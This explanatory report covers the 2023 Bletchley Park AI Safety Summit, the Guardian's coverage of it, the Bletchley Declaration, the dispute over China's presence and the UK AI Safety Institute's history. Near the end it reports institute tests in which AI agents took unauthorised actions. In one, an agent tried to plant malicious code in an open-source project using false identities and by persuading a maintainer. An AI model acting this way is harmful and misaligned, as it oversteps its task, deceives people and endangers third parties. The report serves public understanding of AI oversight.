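# The Guardian's coverage of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

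## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and what did the Guardian publish about it?

The AI Safety Summit was the first international summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where codebreakers worked during the Second World War and where some of the first modern computers ran. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a non-binding statement, the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper with a large international readership online, published articles before and during the summit, as well as reactions to it.

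### Why Sunak called it, and who came

In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to meet by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman. No such summit took place by then. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, met Sunak, discussed the possible danger of AI to human existence, and argued that the UK could lead a summit on governing it. The same month all three signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June, saying that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety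 regulation".

Sunak also had other reasons for holding the summit. His government badly wanted economic growth, and its March 2023 white paper had called specific regulation of large AI models premature. The Week's press review *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, published on the eve of the summit, quoted Chris Smyth of The Times, who counted three aims, "and only one of them has much to do with artificial intelligence". Smyth said the other two were to prove that Britain had recovered from its troubles after Brexit and to show voters a prime minister at ease with technology.

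About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister. Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron, Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau did not attend, and Downing Street denied that their absence was a snub. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The technology executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Nick Clegg of Meta and Elon Musk, whom Sunak interviewed on the evening of the second day at an event formally separate from the summit.

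### Frontier AI, existential risk and present harms

The government restricted the agenda to "frontier AI", its term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The term came out of a policy argument earlier in 2023, to which Anderljung had contributed. The most capable models need enormous computing power to train, so only a few companies can build them. A government could therefore supervise those few models, which are the most likely to have capabilities dangerous to the public, and leave the rest of the industry alone. According to Ritchie and colleagues, critics replied that such rules would centralise power and direct effort towards speculative dangers.

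British officials defended the narrow scope on diplomatic grounds. Other international bodies already dealt with other parts of AI governance, and some of them admitted mainly rich countries. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written by Michael Frank for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia, that belonged to none of the three main existing forums.

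Much of the quarrel over the summit was about two kinds of danger. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Horváthová (2025) quotes in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on the British press. Present harms are those that AI already causes or will soon cause, such as discrimination, job loss and disinformation. Harris argued for addressing them in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

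People on both sides treated "frontier" and "existential" risks as the same thing, but a criminal using an advanced model to mount a cyberattack would be a frontier risk without threatening humanity's survival. Frank grouped the summit's discussions into four topics: misuse, mainly by people outside governments; sudden and unforeseen leaps in what models can do; loss of human control; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, including bias and unemployment. The last topic covers most present harms, so the summit did discuss them, though less than critics wanted. The delegates' published conclusions described current systems as relatively easy to control and not an existential threat.

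Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought the disagreement was about how to divide limited effort. Even the wildest optimist, he wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, would accept that somebody should watch for existential risks. His worry came from cyber security, where governments a decade or two ago warned of a "Cyber 9/11" that never arrived and gave too little attention to the flawed software that let thieves steal data on an industrial scale. The UK government recorded the opposing view, that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing ones. That is true in principle, but it doesn't quite answer Martin's point, since officials have limited time and money and the summit lasted only two days.

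### The Guardian's articles on the summit

This account of the Guardian's coverage relies on works that list, cite or quote its articles, not on the articles themselves. These works show that the paper published a piece and under what headline, and sometimes who wrote it and when. They are not enough to judge the coverage's tone, its reporters' sources or its completeness. Headlines are also an unreliable guide to what an article says. *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023), a study of British headlines on AI, cites earlier research that headlines are written to attract attention even if they mislead readers about the article.

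The fullest list of the Guardian's articles on the summit is in the *Data Policy Digest* of 16 November 2023, a newsletter from Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI. Its appendix on the summit lists three Guardian articles under "scene setting" and two under "reactions". References in later accounts of the summit add a sixth and name the reporters for two of the articles. The table gives each headline, with the longer ones cut at the first break.

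| Guardian headline | When | Reporters on record |
|---|---|---|
| *Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit appears slick* | Before the summit | None |
| *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business* | Before the summit | None |
| *Nick Clegg compares AI clamour to 'moral panic' in 80s over video games* | Before the summit | None |
| *UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger* | 1 November 2023 | Kiran Stacey and Dan Milmo |
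| *'It's not clear we can control it'* | 1 November 2023 | Dan Milmo and Kiran Stacey |
| *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* | Listed among reactions | None |

Only the two articles of 1 November are clearly news reports. Later accounts cite the first as a factual source for the attendance of Wu Zhaohui and of Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and for the American decision to set up an AI safety institute. They cite the second for the attendance of other named guests. Connected by Data did not label its links as news or opinion, and it gave no bylines. Some of the other four headlines read like comment, but that is a guess from the wording. Under "reactions" the group also listed *AI is not the problem, prime minister*, from The Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper.

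The Guardian published at least six articles about the summit. Connected by Data said its list of coverage was incomplete, and the list omits the report on the signing of the Declaration, arguably the most important of the six. The group had also helped to organise an open letter calling for civil society and workers to have a voice at the summit, which could have influenced its choice of articles. However, the list includes an article in The Sun by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a good deal of the government's own material, so the group was not collecting only criticism.

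The Week's review quotes one fragment of the Guardian's own prose. The paper observed that Sunak might lose office before he could attend another summit, but that if the meetings continued "they could be one of his most lasting legacies". The Week named neither the article nor its author, so the remark may come from one of the three earlier pieces in the table or from a seventh. Sunak was still prime minister for the next summit, which Britain co-chaired in Seoul in May 2024. He lost the general election that July, and the summits continued without him in Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva to follow in 2027. None of the later meetings has had the word "safety" in its title, so it is harder to say how much of the legacy is his.

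### Research on the British press before the summit

A search found no study of how newspapers covered the summit itself. The available research goes no later than early summer 2023, so it can only show the reporting habits that British newspapers, including the Guardian, had formed by then.

The Guardian had covered existential risk from AI well before ChatGPT. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for British articles that mentioned both terms and found about 200 between 2007 and June 2023. She quotes several from the Guardian, including a 2016 article on Bostrom and a 2020 article on Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who thought AI was more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

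The usual starting point for the press as a whole is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study in which Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of reporting on AI in six British outlets. These were the Guardian, the Telegraph, the Mail, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired, according to Wolfson College, Cambridge, in its announcement of a talk on the research, *Making Robots Public* (2019). Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, announcement or initiative. Industry accounted for 33% of distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities, according to Nielsen's later summary in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gives the 33% as a share of articles, but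 the study's abstract refers to sources, which supports Nielsen's version. Musk alone appeared in 12% of articles. Left-leaning outlets gave more weight to discrimination, bias and privacy, and right-leaning ones to economics and geopolitics.

Five years later, the headlines seemed more alarming. Roe and Perkins collected 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest group, 248 headlines (37%), warned of impending danger, and another 26% explained the technology or announced a new feature. Of the Guardian's 97 headlines, 31 (32%) warned of impending danger, compared with 47% at The Times. Another 36 (37%) were explanatory, the highest share of any outlet in the study, and only five described something good that AI could do, the lowest share.

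Roe and Perkins's "impending danger" category covers more than existential risk. It includes a Daily Mail headline about AI threatening a quarter of jobs, and job loss is a present harm by the definition above. They also suggest, based on headlines about misuse and failures, that left-leaning papers like the Guardian tended to emphasize ethical problems. Their figures give that little support, since such headlines made up 14% of the Guardian's total and 23% of the Daily Mail's much smaller total.

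In 2023, press coverage could be both industry-led and alarmed. When the heads of the leading AI companies warned of extinction, a newspaper that reported the warning was both taking its story from industry and frightening its readers. Neither study measured how often this happened. Roe and Perkins coded only headlines, not sources, and their collection ended on the day the extinction statement appeared.

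Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) compares 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers between June 2022 and May 2023. The Guardian ran 54 headlines on AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release and nearly five times as many in the six months after. The researchers scored each headline for "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is an alien force beyond human control, by combining nine features, such as whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether the headline asks a question, and whether it mentions dangers like human obsolescence. The Guardian had one of the three highest scores, although its score fell by about 6% after ChatGPT's release. Sanguinetti and Palomo link the high score to the paper's many critical opinion articles by well-known names and to headlines written for search engines and clicks. The index is a rough measure, since its nine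 features are only loosely related (a reliability coefficient of 0.587, where researchers commonly ask for 0.7), and a question mark in a headline can raise the score whatever the article argues.

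## What did governments sign, and why was China's presence disputed?

The British government released the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. The 28 countries that endorsed it included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined almost a year later. The dispute over China's presence had started the week before the summit, when Sunak confirmed that he had invited China.

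### What the Declaration contains

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is about a thousand words long and starts with the benefits of AI. The governments described "enormous global opportunities" for wellbeing, peace and prosperity, and named public services, food security, science, clean energy and climate among the areas that could gain. The third paragraph introduces the risks, beginning with those of daily life. AI systems already operate in housing, employment, health and justice, so the governments saw a need to address fairness, bias, privacy, accountability and human oversight. They added the danger of manipulated and deceptive content, and called all of these issues, most of which are present harms, "critically important".

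The declaration next defines frontier AI as the most advanced general-purpose models, along with some "narrow" systems, built for one kind of task, whose capabilities could cause harm. The governments saw two main dangers, that people may misuse the models on purpose and that developers may fail to keep a model in line with what humans intend. The risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. Journalists most readily quoted the sentence that follows, on the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the models' most significant capabilities.

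In a short passage of the declaration, the governments said that companies developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments also encouraged these companies to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration leaves each company to decide how much testing is enough and does not specify what should happen if a model fails.

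For themselves, the governments set an agenda in two parts:

- To identify the safety risks that they all worry about, and build a shared scientific understanding of them that keeps up as the models improve.
- To develop policies in their own countries according to the level of risk. This part includes more transparency from companies, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government, which Britain and the United States meant to build up in their new safety institutes.

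The second part allows countries' approaches to differ based on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The governments also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

The Declaration does not oblige governments to pass laws or companies to hand over models for testing. It creates no body to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring it. It uses the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" a total of five times. The governments did not call for a pause or slowdown in development. They instead recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that makes the most of the benefits. The text does not mention military uses of AI or use the words "extinction" and "existential".

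Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, found few firm commitments in the declaration, but thought this unsurprising for a first agreement between rivals with conflicting legal systems. He still called it a promising start. The British technology news site UKTN (2023) also judged the declaration a symbolic first step, though it considered the American and Chinese signatures an achievement.

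### The Guardian's headline and the text

Later accounts cite the Guardian's report of 1 November under the headline *UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger*. The headline's main facts are right, since all four endorsed the Declaration and the word "catastrophic" appears in it once. "Danger" is also a fair equivalent for "potential for harm", because both describe something that may not happen.

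The headline attributes catastrophic danger to AI as a whole, whereas the governments wrote only of the most significant capabilities of frontier models. A reader could also take "catastrophic" to mean the end of humanity. Sunak had encouraged that reading in a speech on 26 October that mentioned human extinction, but the governments did not include extinction in the Declaration.

The eleven-word headline leaves out the opportunities the declaration opens with, the everyday risks, the promise to cooperate and the lack of any binding force. The last omission probably matters most, because "sign declaration" can suggest a treaty to someone who reads only the headline, and this document commits its signatories to very little. The article itself may well have covered all of this.

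The Guardian was not alone in picking out the word "catastrophic". The government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), quoted the sentence in full, although its first lines put opportunities ahead of risks. Meyer also quoted it, alongside the passage on human rights, bias and privacy, which he read as a nod to people worried about AI's immediate effects. Other editors led with diplomacy. The South China Morning Post ran a Reuters report of the same agreement under the headline *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Both papers' headlines are defensible, but the Guardian's emphasised what the governments feared rather than what they meant to do about it, which was the Hong Kong paper's focus.

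### The invitation to China

In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) on 26 October, Sunak announced, "And yes – we've invited China." He expected objections, but argued that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted he could not be certain the Chinese would come.

Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, published a letter the same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes it at length. Truss objected to welcoming a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people. She wrote that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI from the West's and saw it as a means of state control and a tool for national security. She cited as a precedent the government's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's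 5G networks. She thought no reasonable person could expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its record on international law.

Other Conservatives were divided. In *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, Forrest and Devlin (2023) quoted Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, who thought the invitation smelled of "appeasement" and that engagement made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, an MP who had also pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, thought the invitation was broadly good news. He accepted that China might learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut China out of the conversation before it began.

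The Guardian covered the row as it happened. The TIME article *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) links to the Guardian's live politics page of 26 October as its source for Truss's criticism.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, made a more careful case for the invitation in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit. It conceded that the invitation seemed to contradict British policy. The government had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge and, with its allies, had blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. But it argued that China was one of the leading countries in AI and had already written detailed rules for it, so Britain needed China in some of the discussions if it wanted to lead on global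 regulation. Chinese attendance would also have a tactical benefit, partly making up for the absence of several leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. Chatham House advised the government to take a long-term approach, persuading doubters at home and among its allies while guarding against the risks.

This is a better answer to Duncan Smith than to Truss. China's reliability hardly matters if the purpose was to hear a major AI power's views and raise British concerns with it, but it matters a great deal if the purpose was an agreement that China would have to keep.

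### What Wu Zhaohui said, and which rooms he entered

Wu, the Chinese vice-minister, shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters, using an official translation, reported that he offered to hold more dialogue on AI safety and contribute to an international framework for governing AI. He also said that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI, and called for making the technology available to the public "on open source terms". Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* that the delegation asked for a larger role for developing countries and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier.

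On 17 October the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall and Gordon that Wu was alluding to those controls when he spoke of every nation's right to AI. Drexel also noticed Wu's defence of openly released models. China benefits from them, while some people in the West had begun to worry that anyone could misuse the most powerful ones.

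British ministers had planned to limit China to the first day and reserve the second, Thursday, for countries they called "like-minded". Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported on Thursday that Chinese representatives were not included in that day's talks. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry announced the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday, though Britain had not listed him and he did not appear in the group photograph. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray (2023) also place him in closed-door meetings that day and say that nobody publicly acknowledged his presence at the time.

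The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the plan for the second day included two meetings. Sunak was to gather a small group for one discussion while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, led a meeting of ministers. Wu probably attended the ministers' meeting, not Sunak's. The government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the leaders' session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that agreed to work together on testing new models, and China is not among them. When reporters asked why, Sunak defended the partial invitation as consistent with Britain's policy of working with China where it could and guarding against the risks.

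### What a signature on a non-binding text shows

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had predicted that it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong."

Sunak had plainly refuted the second group, since China had signed the Declaration the day before. The signature does not refute Truss's objection, because she expected China to break its promises and the Declaration contains hardly any that a government could break. Her moral objection to receiving officials of a repressive state does not depend on what they signed. Sunak also partly accommodated his critics by excluding China from the agreement on testing, the part of the summit closest to practical cooperation.

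By signing, China did show it was willing to name certain risks in public alongside the United States, and to accept wording about loss of control and catastrophic harm. That had some value in 2023. Concern about advanced AI was less common in China than in the West, but it was growing among scientists. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, had co-written a paper a week before the summit that called for tighter regulation. According to a Financial Times report cited by Meyer, several Chinese academics who came to Bletchley had signed a statement asking for stricter measures than the Declaration's.

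Drexel doubted that the agreement meant much. He said the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China", above all over AI, and American diplomats complained that Beijing put its wider rivalry with Washington ahead of common interests such as climate. China might be taking part out of real concern, or to buy time for its own developers. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms when they agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The comparison supports the idea that enemies can cooperate on a narrow issue. But that treaty was binding and provided for inspections, so it is evidence of what a later AI agreement might achieve, not of this one's strength.

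Hall and Ray suspected that the choice of subject had made agreement easier, arguing that vague long-term risks may unite governments more readily than disputes over disinformation or copyright. The Declaration only partly fits that reading, because it also mentions bias, privacy and deceptive content. But it mentions them only in general terms, and no government had to settle a disagreement about them to sign.

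### The later summits

Later statements offer a better test of the signatures than the first one could.

| Summit | Statement | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
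| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when an AI system poses a "severe risk", for example by helping someone obtain biological weapons or by evading human oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. This gives Truss some support, since China held back when the subject moved from general concern to specific thresholds. But one refusal is weak evidence, and China may have had other reasons.

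Nine months later, in Paris, Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit statement. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted 61 signatories, including China. Britain, which had founded the summit series, found the statement unclear on global governance and weak on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral action, diversity and the environment. Caroli noted that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents, and many of the civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were dismayed.

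All three countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose official text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. That is three times as many names as at Bletchley, but they agreed to even less. The declaration consists of voluntary initiatives on access, skills, science and energy, and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He said that people had discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. The White House's representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI altogether.

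Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of its two priorities is the reliable and responsible development of AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

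## What was the UK AI Safety Institute set up to do?

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, to examine the most advanced AI models before and after release and tell ministers what those models could do. The Bletchley Declaration left companies to decide how much to test their own models, and the institute was meant to let the state test them too. The institute had no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a company from releasing one.

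### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak's government funded with £100 million in spring 2023 to build up Britain's own capabilities in large general-purpose models and encourage their use. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government later turned the team towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead it. Hogarth had signed an open letter that March asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 26 October Sunak announced the institute that would replace it.

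Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed with the science and technology department. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed the money.

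### The remit and its limits

The government set out the institute's job in its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out basic research on safety, and help governments, companies and researchers share information. Its early tests would cover four areas:

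- **Misuse:** whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, obtain weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale.
- **Effects on society:** biased answers, discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **Safeguards:** how easily an attacker can get around a model's protections.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive the people operating it, copy itself or adapt to their attempts to intervene.

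The government argued that most testing took place inside the leading AI companies, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that no common standard existed. It also argued that only governments could test for some national security risks, because doing so requires very sensitive knowledge. This second point is probably the best argument for a state body, since companies lack the secret information needed to check a model's answers.

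In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan wrote that the institute was "not a regulator itself". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The leading companies had already pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

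Some of this caution had a scientific basis. The government admitted that testers can miss what a model is able to do, so a certificate of safety could mislead people. But the decision not to give the institute a right to obtain models was political, in line with Sunak's view that Britain should not "rush to regulate".

### The testing plan of 2 November

On the day of the launch, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to a plan for testing the next generation of models. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

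According to the UK government's statement of the outcome, the governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared standards, and share results with other countries where a model would be released. Developers remained responsible for testing their models and fixing faults. The plan was voluntary, with no penalties for not following it.

The statement contains no explicit promise by any company to hand over a model; that promise comes from the government's other accounts of the meeting. According to the UK government's summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. A week later Donelan told MPs, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that Britain welcomed the companies' commitments to let the institute test models before release. Nobody specified what counted as appropriate, or how long before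 release the testers should get a model.

Britain also had a weak claim to test most of the models, because the plan made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders tested the models developed in its own country, and eight of the ten companies were American. Britain's access to the American models therefore depended on the companies' goodwill.

Several people at the summit doubted that voluntary promises would be enough. They suggested eventually putting the promises into law, and some proposed that governments assume certain models are dangerous until their developers prove otherwise. The participants left both ideas for later summits.

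### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit, and later accounts cite the Guardian's report of 1 November for this. Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which also announced a testing partnership with Singapore.

At first the American government had more legal backing than the British. An executive order that President Biden signed two days before the summit required developers to report the training and safety tests of models more advanced than any then in existence, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. As in Britain, developers gave access to the models themselves voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under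 which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US standards agency, which housed the American institute, access to major new models before and after release. Not every leading company had such an agreement.

The partnership has continued under new governments in both countries. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026, the British institute published a joint assessment with the American center of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

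### The international scientific report

The summit's other lasting product is a regular review of research on advanced AI. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. The institute housed its secretariat, but the writers had full control of its content.

The first edition, an interim report titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in time for the Seoul summit. Seventy-five experts contributed to it, and thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of its advisory panel. China, which had no part in the testing plan, nominated a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

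The report covered more topics than the summit had, examining bias, job losses, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also described disagreements among experts. Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The second group turned out to be closer to the truth.

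The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps rival governments support it. It is weak as a warning system because it summarises existing research, and the companies do not publish everything they know. Even so, new editions followed in 2025 and 2026, and ministers have used them. The British government cited the 2025 edition when it explained the institute's new name.

### Why "safety" became "security"

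The Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement published by the UK Parliament, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He said its work dealt with serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

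The founding document listed bias and discrimination among the subjects of the first tests, which is hard to reconcile with the word "always". The institute's public remit therefore narrowed when its name changed. The remit still included loss of control, since Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw the UK institute turning towards defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle announced that partnership but said its purpose was to study threats, not to supply AI to the armed forces.

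In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of government.

### A recent test

The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A series of tests in July 2026 showed both the value and the dangers of this work. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute gave cybersecurity tasks to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools with little supervision. To find the limits of the models' abilities, the testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

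In ten of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

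These figures show that a model may go well beyond its task in order to complete it, which is the kind of surprise the institute was founded to detect. They don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where the filters are on. The institute's precautions also failed, since its agents reached people who had nothing to do with the test.

### Did the companies give access?

The largest developers have given the institute access to their models, at least recently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that the company gave the institute its model when it was time for testing, and that the testers worked as fast as a technology start-up. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute had received recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The next month he told Sandle of Reuters that it had early access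 to almost every frontier model from Western companies.

Outsiders cannot check the full record. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each provided their latest models, and Narayan declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The gap matters most for Elon Musk's xAI. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's work had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). It is not publicly known whether the institute saw the model first.

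Access to a model also gives the institute no control over its release. In a House of Lords debate in June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but did not offer the power.

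Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models. By August 2026 it had not done so, though Narayan said he would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped working. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a separate regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

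### The American alternative

The United States also began with a voluntary scheme but has used much more force. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. In late June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

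In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, an article for the legal affairs site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. He had made the argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises Trump. No single step creates a licence, he wrote there, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model will hardly treat the next request as optional. One peer in the June debate took the more charitable view that Washington had simply used the law available to it to deal with a security flaw. That would explain the action against Anthropic, but not OpenAI's decision to hold back its own model.

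Britain published its institute's remit on the first day and gave the institute no power over model releases. The American government has shown that it can take a model off the market, but by October it had not published its framework for reviewing models, so companies and the public could not see which models it covered or what standard they had to meet. The American arrangement is much more likely to stop a dangerous release, though it is harder to hold to account than the British one.

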